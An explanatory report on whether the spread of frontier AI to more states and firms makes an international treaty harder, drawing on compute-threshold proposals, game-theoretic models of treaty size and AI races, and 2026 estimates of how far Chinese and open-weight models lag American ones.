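# Does the spread of frontier AI to more states and firms make international agreement harder?

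## What is the argument that the spread of AI makes agreement harder?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Companies in the United States and China dominate the field, and CNA's *US-China AI race* quotes the analyst Paul Triolo as saying in September 2026 that no one else comes close. The dangers that researchers attribute to these systems cross borders, and include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons and a loss of human control over the systems. Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss some of these dangers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. That agreement does not limit how powerful a system either country may build.

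Some researchers who want an international agreement to limit AI urge governments to hurry. They argue that AI is spreading because training is getting cheaper, algorithms are improving, and companies are publishing trained models for anyone to download. If this continues, they say, more states and firms will be able to build dangerous systems, and a small group of governments will find it harder to stop them.

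### What a treaty would have to control

Training an AI model takes far more equipment than running it. In training, software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. The weights of the largest publicly released models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

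Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A large training run needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders may be able to notice it. This makes it possible to set a compute threshold, a rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest draft treaty of this type. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train,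 so the treaty would ban another training run of that size.

As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers need less training compute to reach a given capability, so models with that capability can fall below a fixed compute threshold. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, at which the same drop would take under fourteen months. For this reason, the draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms.

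Chips improve too, so each dollar buys more calculations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two trends in one expression. In simplified notation, it is *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)), where *i* is the money spent on compute, *h* converts money into calculations and *a* converts calculations into performance, *p*. Both *h* and *a* rise over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

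An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A chokepoint is a stage of supply held by so few firms or states that they can deny it to others. Advanced chips are the main example. A small number of factories make virtually all of them, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers, and the United States uses this position to limit what China can buy. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) lists three advantages regulators have while AI depends on huge data centres: they have few developers to watch, they can use training compute as an early sign of capability, and they can count and withhold the physical hardware. Kembery expects smaller, hidden and open-weight models to erode all three.

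### The five steps

The argument from spread runs as follows:

1. More actors become able to build or run dangerous AI systems.
2. An effective deal must therefore bind more of them.
3. With more parties, bargaining, monitoring and punishment become harder.
4. The controls by which a few states could restrain everyone else weaken as well.
5. Waiting therefore makes an effective agreement less feasible.

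The access effect supports the opening claim, at least for any fixed level of capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives the growing number of developers as a reason to rely less on controlling development and more on preparing society for the consequences.

The argument also assumes that when more actors can build frontier AI, more parties must agree. Only states sign treaties, so a new laboratory in California or Shanghai gives a government one more company to regulate but doesn't add a party to a deal between the United States and China. The number of necessary parties grows when the ability reaches a state that would neither join willingly nor yield to pressure. Scher and colleagues think such states matter a great deal, because a single holdout could continue development alone. They roughly estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American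 pause, and that the next country would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint pause.

Political scientists commonly hold that larger groups cooperate less easily, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, starts from this view to model a pause between two powers. The draft treaty tries to avoid the problem by calling for nearly every state to comply but giving the power to amend the terms to a council that begins with two members, the United States and China. This design makes bargaining easier among the council's members but helps much less with monitoring, since inspectors would still have to look for chips in every country that has them.

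The weakening of controls would be a problem even if the number of parties stayed the same. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Governments could at first guard the enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough soil, and the controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Toner believes the same is true of any fixed AI capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. She is more hopeful about limiting how many players can assemble the giant clusters that frontier training requires.

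Her distinction helps with a disagreement about whether AI has a chokepoint. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, while Barnett, Kembery, and Scher and colleagues treat the supply of chips as one. Chips can be a bottleneck for the newest systems but a poor one for abilities that a few processors can already deliver. A treaty that forbids a fixed level of capability can therefore rely on chip controls at first, but they become less effective as fewer chips are needed to reach that level.

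The conclusion about waiting also assumes that delay brings no offsetting gain. Scher and colleagues give good reasons to think delay is harmful. More chips will be in more places, governments may build secret facilities, and once someone has trained a dangerous model, a treaty must control its use as well as its training. They also concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. If a serious accident or better evidence of danger later changed minds, a deal could become politically easier even as it became technically harder. The five steps address only the technical difficulty.

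### Developers, followers and users

People often call the spread of frontier AI "proliferation", a word borrowed from nuclear policy. The term covers at least three groups of actors, and a treaty would have to set different obligations for each.

Frontier developers, which train the most capable AI systems of the day, are few, rich and conspicuous. A treaty would require them to stop or cap the training their business depends on, let inspectors into their data centres and, in the version by Scher and colleagues, give up certain kinds of research. This is a large sacrifice, but governments know which developers would have to make it.

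Followers reach the same level later. They may do so through their own research, cheaper training or distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models without permission, and China called the charge groundless, as reported in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A treaty would require followers to forgo a capability they have never had while the leaders keep theirs, and to declare and perhaps surrender control of their chips. Some would see this as a bad bargain. The draft treaty offers followers security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and allows sanctions against those who refuse.

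Users, who run or adapt models that someone else built, are by far the largest group. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, now build on Chinese ones. Users could not all sign a treaty, so it would have to rely on their governments to police them or on the original developers not to publish the weights. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, which they consider not dangerous enough to restrict.

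A rise in the number of users is thus weak evidence that a treaty needs more parties. The number of users becomes important if the weights of a dangerous model get out, because enforcement then has to cover small clusters of chips in every country. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes common American and Chinese safety guidelines so that attackers cannot turn to the laxer country's models. Zheng Lefeng, replying to him in the same collection, doubts that two countries are enough, since attackers could look for the least regulated system anywhere.

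### Barnett's closing window

Barnett's paper is the fullest current statement of the argument. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, and he co-wrote the draft treaty with three others. He asks whether major governments could still restrain AI development if they came to believe that it posed unacceptable risks.

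Barnett assumes a regime modelled on that treaty. Under it, states would ban training above a compute threshold, gather all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip from the factory. They would also verify one another's compliance and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. He describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to run such a regime, sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

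| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Erosion of the threshold | Algorithmic progress; new methods and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Their development; their release; release of autonomous models | | |
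| Political feasibility | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Company influence; refusal of verification; lack of enforcement |

Distributed training splits one large run across many clusters, each of which may be too small for the rules to cover. Inference scaling gives a model more computing time on each problem, which can make it more capable without further training.

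The ratings roughly reflect whether governments could remove each obstacle. They cannot undo the discovery of a better algorithm, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted. But a government that refuses inspections can change its mind. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their distrust.

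Barnett discusses the number of actors under geopolitical changes, one of his fifteen pathways. The United States and China now lead both in AI and in world politics, so each could bring its allies into a deal. If AI development spread across more countries, he writes, coordination would be harder because there would be "more individual actors to appease". He adds that more states might stop aligning with either power. He makes this argument in a sentence or two and offers no evidence specifically for it. His chart of how the pathways cause or worsen one another shows none of the other fourteen leading to geopolitical changes, so it does not show cheaper training increasing the number of necessary signatories.

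The paper therefore focuses mainly on the loss of control and the harm of waiting, and largely assumes that spread adds parties and that added parties obstruct a deal. Several pathways do not require spread. If a single leading company trained a model that could automate AI research, Barnett would count that as a grave loss of control even if the number of developers had not changed.

The result also depends on how strict a treaty is. Barnett's regime aims at near-certainty that nobody is training a forbidden model anywhere, so even a modest number of untracked chips can undermine it, however small their share of the world's total. He acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much lower assurance. An agreement that only slowed the largest training runs could still work with many more untracked chips.

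Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much, or what abilities a model will have before someone trains it. This is a sensible argument for precaution, especially where the early steps are cheap, such as keeping records of where chips go. But it is not a forecast, because the same uncertainty prevents anyone from showing that the window for agreement will close by a given year, or that it is still open.

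### Three objections

The main replies to the argument accept that AI is spreading but dispute what follows from it. One is that the concentration of AI matters more than the number of developers. Chan notes that the vast majority of top models and the most powerful computing clusters are in two countries. Those two governments might therefore settle most of the matter, however many small developers appear. Another reply is that leading developers keep moving ahead, because the efficiency gains that let a small developer reach an old level of performance also let a rich one go further. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. The last is that fear of spread can itself motivate a deal. There is some sign of this in AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, which reports American and Chinese plans in May 2026 for a protocol to stop criminals,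 terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest systems.

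## Why does the number of parties matter to a treaty?

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason for expecting small groups to cooperate more readily than large ones. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) studied public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped pay for them. He argued that self-interested people will not supply such a good "unless the number of individuals in a group is quite small", or unless someone coerces or rewards them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who quotes this passage, says people soon began calling it the zero contribution thesis.

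Suppose a measure costs 10 and yields benefits of 30, which the group divides equally. In a group of two, a member who pays for the whole measure receives 15 and comes out 5 ahead. In a group of ten, the same member receives 3 and loses 7, although the group still gains 20. Everyone in the larger group would rather free ride, enjoying the benefits of others' restraint or effort without contributing. Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay for the good alone. Such a group will get the good, though perhaps less than is ideal, and the other members will get it free.

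This example depends on members dividing a fixed benefit, which describes safety from dangerous AI poorly. If a treaty prevents a catastrophe, one country's safety doesn't reduce another's, so a government has as much to gain in a world of two hundred countries as in a world of two. If having more parties still makes agreement harder, it must be mainly because organising them and punishing those who cheat is difficult.

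### Catching and punishing cheats

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes several ways in which a larger number of states makes cooperation harder. One is that negotiation becomes more complicated. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had to find an interest they shared, while in 1914 diplomats had to work out which of many states mattered and what each wanted. A bigger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, misreads what others are doing or is too weak at home to respond to it.

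More parties also make it harder to punish a cheat without harming others. Oye illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each suspect does better by confessing whatever the others do, though all would do better if everyone kept silent. Two suspects who expect to face this choice repeatedly can discourage each other from confessing by playing tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move. With twenty suspects, a confession meant to punish one cheat also harms the eighteen who stayed silent, and they may start confessing too.

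A government that answered a breach of an AI treaty by restarting its own dangerous training runs would endanger every other party along with the violator. Cutting off the violator's supply of chips would be a much better-targeted punishment. Chokepoints in the chip supply therefore matter for bargaining among the parties as well as for controlling outsiders.

*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane 1985) lists three influences on cooperation: the number of players, how far their interests overlap, and how much they care about future dealings. It also stresses institutions, because they affect whether reciprocity works. Oye similarly argues that an agreed list of violations reduces disputes, and that a common enforcement body can punish the violator without punishing everyone else. But states must already cooperate a good deal to set up such a body.

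Laboratory experiments are a weak guide to how the number of parties affects a treaty. Martinez-Martinez and Normann point out that most experiments on group size use games that end after a finite number of rounds. Players who know which round is the last have no future cooperation to protect in it, and expecting others to cheat then can tempt them to cheat in earlier rounds. Governments, by contrast, rarely know when their dealings with one another will end.

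### A treaty in numbers

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, turned Olson's claim into a numerical model. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found with two different models that treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997) explains why with very simple mathematics.

Each country either cooperates or defects. If *z* countries cooperate, the payoffs are:

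- *bz* for a country that defects
- −*c* + *dz* for a country that cooperates

Here *c* is the cost of cooperating, *b* is what a defector gains from each cooperating country, and *d* is what a cooperator gains from each cooperating country, including itself. Barrett restricts these values so that each country does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but the group does best when every country cooperates.

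If *b* = *d* = 2 and *c* = 5, which meets his conditions for three or more countries, a country that cooperates alone gives up 5 and receives 2, a net loss of 3. If two cooperate, each receives 4, a net loss of 1. If three cooperate, each receives 6, a net gain of 1.

Now suppose countries can choose whether to join a treaty. Members decide together whether to cooperate, while each outsider decides for itself and so always defects. If there are only three countries and all have joined, one leaving would mean the other two each lose 1 by continuing to cooperate. They would therefore stop, and all three would get nothing. Each country can foresee this, so none leaves.

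With six countries, each would get −5 + 12 = 7 if all cooperated. This is far better, but it doesn't last, because a country that leaves a large treaty can count on the others to keep cooperating.

| Treaty members | Each member gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 |

Countries have a reason to stay in the treaty only when it has three members. No outsider wants to join those three, because an outsider gets 6 and a fourth member would get 3. So in a world of six countries, three cooperate and gain 1 each, while the other three stay out and gain 6 each. Together the six gain 21, half of the 42 they would gain if all of them cooperated.

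Barrett reaches the same limit when the countries meet repeatedly and can punish cheating. Under the punishment he considers, called Getting-Even, a country that has cheated must cooperate alone for as long as it cheated, while all the others defect and enjoy the benefit. In the example, each punishing country receives 2 per round. If the countries returned to full cooperation instead, each would receive 1 in a world of three but 7 in a world of six. The others would therefore carry out the punishment in a world of three, but in a world of six they would be better off forgiving the cheat at once, and a country thinking of cheating would know this.

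Barrett requires treaties to be collectively rational, meaning that the countries that have to impose a punishment must not all prefer to drop it. Full cooperation among *N* countries passes this test only if *N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*, which is 3.5 in the example. Barrett argues that nobody would believe a threat to defect forever after a single violation, because diplomats can meet and renegotiate. Older theory had relied on that threat to suggest that any number of patient countries could cooperate.

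The largest number of countries that can cooperate varies widely with the problem. With *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4, Barrett's limit is two countries. With *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 149, it is 150, though each country gives up 149 to gain 150. In this model, the problems that permit huge treaties are those where a treaty brings little overall gain. When cooperation is very valuable, countries that walk away to punish a cheat lose a lot themselves, so their threat to do it is hard to believe.

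In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, but whether three or more can depends on the payoffs. This favours a deal between the United States and China alone.

Barrett acknowledges that his theory leaves out a good deal. It assumes that all countries are identical and that the only way to punish one is to stop providing the shared benefit. Other penalties can support a larger treaty, and he credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring countries from free riding on the Montreal Protocol on ozone. He also distinguishes breaking a treaty from refusing to join one. International law does not require countries to sign treaties, so an AI treaty could fail because too many capable states stayed out, even if it had excellent inspectors and every member complied.

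### Why economists so often get three

In Barrett's model, countries face a yes-or-no choice, but in many other models they choose how much to contribute. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) surveys these other models for climate treaties and shows that, under a common set of assumptions, at most three countries will join.

In a simple model of an emissions treaty, each country's benefit rises in proportion to the other countries' cuts, while the cost of its own cuts rises with their square, so each further cut costs more than the last. The treaty sets each member's cut to maximize the members' combined net gain, so each new member increases the cut required of the others. In suitable units, each of *m* members cuts by *m* − 1, for a net gain of (*m* − 1)²/2. A country that leaves makes no cuts and gains (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2) from the smaller cuts that the remaining members then make.

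In a treaty with three members, staying and leaving are both worth 2, so no member has a reason to leave. With four members, staying is worth 4.5 and leaving is worth 6. The limit is three however serious the problem is, because the costs and benefits per unit cancel out of the comparison.

Real treaties often have many more than three members, and Harstad notes that economists call this the paradox of international agreements. The number three comes from the particular curves in the model, and other curves can give larger groups. Sanctions, payments to reluctant countries and foresight can also help. A country thinking of leaving a treaty of five may stay because it realises that the remaining four would lose another member and shrink to three. By this reasoning Harstad derives possible treaties of five, eight, thirteen and twenty members.

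More members can make promises easier to keep. In another of Harstad's models, all cooperation ends permanently after one country cheats. The more members there are, the more a cheat has to lose, so each country will honour a larger commitment. But Barrett doesn't find such a permanent punishment credible, because everyone would want to restart the deal. Whether more members help or hurt compliance depends on how far governments could resist restarting cooperation after a breach, and neither model is enough to determine that for AI.

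### When one violator is enough

In the models so far, each country's restraint does some good whatever the others do, but this is not true for every danger. If a release from a single laboratory could start a pandemic, careful work at all the others would not prevent it. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good because it is only as strong as its worst provider. Oye gives a related example from trade, where a strategic embargo can fail if just one supplier sells the target what it needs.

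If each party to a treaty complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all n parties comply is 0.95^n, which falls as n grows.

| Parties | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 |

To keep the chance that all twenty parties comply at 0.90, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.995. Inspectors would have to reduce the risk that any one state cheats from one in twenty to about one in two hundred.

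Independence is a strong assumption, however, because states watch each other, belong to alliances and respond to the same events. A frightening accident could make all of them more careful, and a cheap new training method could tempt many of them at once. If all twenty always acted alike, the chance of full compliance would be 0.95, the same as for one state. If violations tended to come from one state at a time, the chance could be lower than 0.36, and in the extreme case zero. Estimating the chance of full compliance therefore requires some knowledge of how the parties' decisions are connected, as well as how likely each party is to comply.

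Some parties would be more likely to cheat than others, and a count of signatories doesn't capture this. A country with no large data centres and no prospect of getting them would add almost nothing to the danger by signing. A state with thousands of unmonitored chips and a bitter rival might add more than all the other parties combined.

A weakest-link danger also changes why a country might cheat. A country that knows its own violation would destroy the benefit for everyone, itself included, can't hope to free ride, so its main worry is that another country will cheat. Oye describes this situation as a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a deer only if all of them keep their places, but each is tempted to chase a rabbit in case another leaves first. Reassuring countries that the others will comply therefore matters more than punishing violations. This is encouraging when governments agree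 about the danger, but reassurance won't restrain a government that thinks the danger is imaginary.

### Which model fits AI?

How much the number of parties matters depends on the danger and the kind of treaty. Some AI risks build up gradually. If competition leads developers to rush, each one that slows down may relieve some of the pressure on the rest, so a treaty covering most frontier development would be useful even if a few companies stayed outside it. Barrett's payoffs are a reasonable starting point for analyzing such an agreement.

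Other risks look more like weakest-link problems. If one developer publishes the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen, its competitors cannot undo the release by holding back their own models. The lone holdout that Scher and colleagues fear poses the same kind of danger. A treaty that covers 90% of the world's training compute could still fail to prevent such dangers because of the other 10%.

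Even then, only an actor able to do the damage can be the weakest link. If a holdout is several years behind, the others have time to offer it a deal or cut off its chips, but they have very little time if it is only a few months behind. By this reasoning, spread is dangerous because it increases the number of states that could soon break the agreement.

Barrett's model also assumes that each further cooperator benefits a cooperating country at least as much as a defecting one. In a technological race the opposite may be true. When rivals stop training, a country that secretly continues gains a commercial and perhaps a military lead, while a country that also stops does not. Barrett shows that Getting-Even then no longer works reliably, because a country may gain by not doing its part in the punishment. His figure for the largest stable treaty may therefore be too high for AI.

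On the other hand, his model concerns benefits from which nobody can be excluded, whereas members of an AI treaty could withhold some benefits from outsiders. Outsiders would still enjoy a lower risk of catastrophe, but they might not get access to advanced chips or the best American and Chinese models. If that access is valuable enough, staying outside would no longer be the attractive choice it is in the six-country example, where outsiders do six times as well as members.

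### Small cores in a large world

Barrett's example can be read as an argument against the fear that spread makes agreement harder. The treaty had three members in a world of three countries and also in a world of six. The required number of members comes from dividing the cost of cooperating by the gain from each cooperator, so it does not depend on the total number of countries. In a world of sixty, three cooperating countries would still gain 1 each.

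These three form a critical group, the smallest set of actors whose cooperation is enough to make an agreement worthwhile to them. The idea owes much to Thomas Schelling, whose 1978 work Barrett cites for payoffs of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* also notes that a subgroup much smaller than the whole may benefit even when only its own members contribute. Those members still have to agree on terms among themselves, though, and they may resent that so many others benefit without contributing.

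The spread of frontier AI to more countries does not necessarily increase the number of parties a treaty needs. If each outsider can do only limited harm, restraint by a core group of countries is still valuable without them. But if an outsider can cause the catastrophe the treaty exists to prevent, the core group has to include it, whether or not the original members want it there.

An agreement among a few states can achieve more when those states are much larger developers than the rest. If two states have most of the computing power, their restraint may remove most of the risk, and an agreement among twenty minor developers could not replace it. In the extreme case, which Olson calls a privileged group, one member would act alone. Barrett thinks ozone protection came close to this, since industrial countries gained so much from banning the harmful chemicals that each would have wanted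 a ban even if no other country had one. For frontier AI, two governments stopping together is more plausible than one stopping alone, because a government that stopped alone would fear giving its rival the lead.

Inequality between countries can also make agreement harder. Harstad reports that differences between countries often make stable groups smaller, and that the states with most to gain may have to pay the others to take part. A bargain between the United States and China that protected their lead might suit them both but offend others whose cooperation they later needed.

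Political scientists have debated the role of dominant states for decades, mostly with trade in mind. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* recounts that theorists in the early 1970s treated free trade as a public good whose supply needed something like a privileged group, with one leading power. Critics later attacked each part of this view. Snidal's *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985) distinguishes a leader that provides benefits from one that coerces others, and argues that cooperation can outlast a leader's decline. Hovi and Rasch's *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (1986) agrees with that conclusion but considers Snidal's defence ill-founded and supplies a different model. The debate gives some reason to think that several strong states can replace a single leader, but much less reason to think that many weak states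 can.

A few countries can also run an arrangement that affects many others. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* describes the Group of Seven as such an arrangement, in which the leaders and finance officials of a club of rich countries work together to stabilise the world economy. The draft AI treaty's council of two has a similar purpose, but states outside it would have to obey terms they may have had little say in.

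Oye warns that when fewer players cooperate, they usually gain less than the full group would have, and their deal often harms outsiders. Those outsiders may respond by undermining the smaller deal or pressing to widen it. In the 1930s Britain responded to the spread of exclusive trading blocs by securing preferential access to its empire. The worrying equivalent for AI would be a group of excluded states pooling their chips. Admitting members in stages might make that less likely.

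### What more teams do to a race

Adding developers may also change what happens if states fail to reach a deal. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety.

Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends in disaster. When *μ* is high, ability matters much more to winning than reducing safety does.

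The model also includes enmity, *e*, which is how much teams mind losing. It runs from zero, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to one, where another team's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do, and the teams can't make agreements.

When no team knows any team's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Adding teams reduces each one's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by taking risks. Adding teams has a different effect when teams know their own ability but not their rivals'. The table gives the chance of disaster for two and five teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

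| What teams know | Ability matters little, high enmity (*μ* = 1, *e* = 1) | Ability matters a lot, moderate enmity (*μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% → 80% | 0% → 0% |
| Only their own | 67% → 83% | 3% → 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% → 83% | 10% → 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer in the middle row of the last column, where each team knows only its own ability. In that case weak teams take the risks, and with five teams instead of two, there is a better chance that at least one is strong enough to win without taking them. If every team's ability is public, the leader worries about the team just behind it, and that team tends to be closer when there are more teams.

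The model is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts. It assumes that every team is equally hostile to the others and has the same range of abilities, and that there is a single race with one winner. It leaves out governments, inspectors and any chance to slow down after a warning. It mainly shows that the effect of the number of teams depends on what developers know and on how much faster they can go by taking fewer safety precautions. Frontier companies publish many test results but keep some of their best systems private, so they fall somewhere between the last two rows.

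Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them and making agreements that stop the race to the bottom. Where having more racers raises the danger, it gives governments a stronger reason to want a deal. But it also makes it more dangerous to punish cheating by resuming the race, and by Barrett's reasoning that makes the threat less believable.

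## Who is at or near the AI frontier now?

In late November 2026, four American companies had the leading AI models, and at least five Chinese companies were probably within about a year of them. The table sorts developers by the age of the frontier model that their best public model can match.

| Tier | Rule | Developers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | Matches the best model of six months earlier | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | United States |
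| Following | Matches the best model of about a year earlier | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi, Z.ai; xAI | China; United States |
| Adapting | Builds mainly on weights that another developer trained | Too many to count; examples are Cursor, CyberAgent and AI Singapore | Many |

These placings rest mainly on the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. By the end of May 2026, OpenAI's best model had scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had scored 152. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the same four American companies were ahead of every Chinese one on a different index. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts only three American champions,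 so one of the four places is open to dispute.

The second tier is less certain. Epoch had not scored DeepSeek's V4, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May 2026 that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. Xiaomi is included because Tom's Hardware names it among China's frontier laboratories, which is weaker evidence. xAI qualifies on Grok 4, its July 2025 model, and its newer models may belong in the top tier. ByteDance, MiniMax and Tencent also train models, and some might qualify if there were better evidence.

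### What a stricter or looser rule does

The number of frontier developers depends heavily on how far behind a company can be and still count. The next table applies four cutoffs to Epoch's scores as of 28 May 2026. A company qualifies if its best model at least matches the world's top score as of three, six, nine or twelve months earlier.

| Maximum lag | Score needed | Companies added at this step | Total | Countries |
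|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 156.6 | Google, OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| 6 months | 153.5 | Anthropic, Meta | 4 | 1 |
| 9 months | 150.0 | Alibaba, Moonshot | 6 | 2 |
| 12 months | 147.3 | xAI, Z.ai | 8 | 2 |

The totals are minimums because Epoch can score only models with enough public test results. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek would add one company to each of the last two rows.

The cutoffs are also more precise than the scores. Anthropic misses the three-month cutoff by less than half a point, and Z.ai misses the nine-month cutoff by 0.06 points, although Epoch's uncertainty range for Z.ai's score is more than nine points wide. The number of countries depends less on the choice of cutoff. Loosening it from three months to twelve raises the number of companies from two to eight, but the number of countries only from one to two.

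### How far behind are the followers?

A follower's lag is the time it takes to reach a capability after the leader does. Most available measurements of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Since the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese and the best closed models are American, these comparisons are a fair guide to China's lag, though Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

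From January to May 2026, open-weight models were on average four months behind the world's leading models, according to Epoch. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better. It counted the leading model as not clearly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of many recalculations, each based on a random resample of the test results.

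This test is generous because it counts a near-tie as catching up. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out in November 2025, so under the stricter test Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. By the end of May, the lag had grown to more than six months because no better open-weight model had appeared.

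Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap had grown slightly. Epoch says the true gap may be larger than it measured. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Developers of closed models also sometimes hold back their most capable models.

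Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in July 2026, but only for cyberattack skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

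The longer figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. On one of these attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it considers this evidence weaker. The networks also lack active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would fare against a well-protected company.

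Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them, and open-weight models may have fallen further behind after those jumps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber skills. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

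### Where the nine-month figure comes from

In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. In its headline, it blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The nine-month figure came from The Information and applied only under a particular condition.

The South Korean broadcaster SBS summarised that report in *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*. According to a single unnamed source, people inside DeepSeek estimated that their gap with the best American models could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if American companies blocked distillation completely. This is one company's forecast about a situation that had not yet arisen, but it is worth taking seriously because DeepSeek's staff should know how much they rely on American models.

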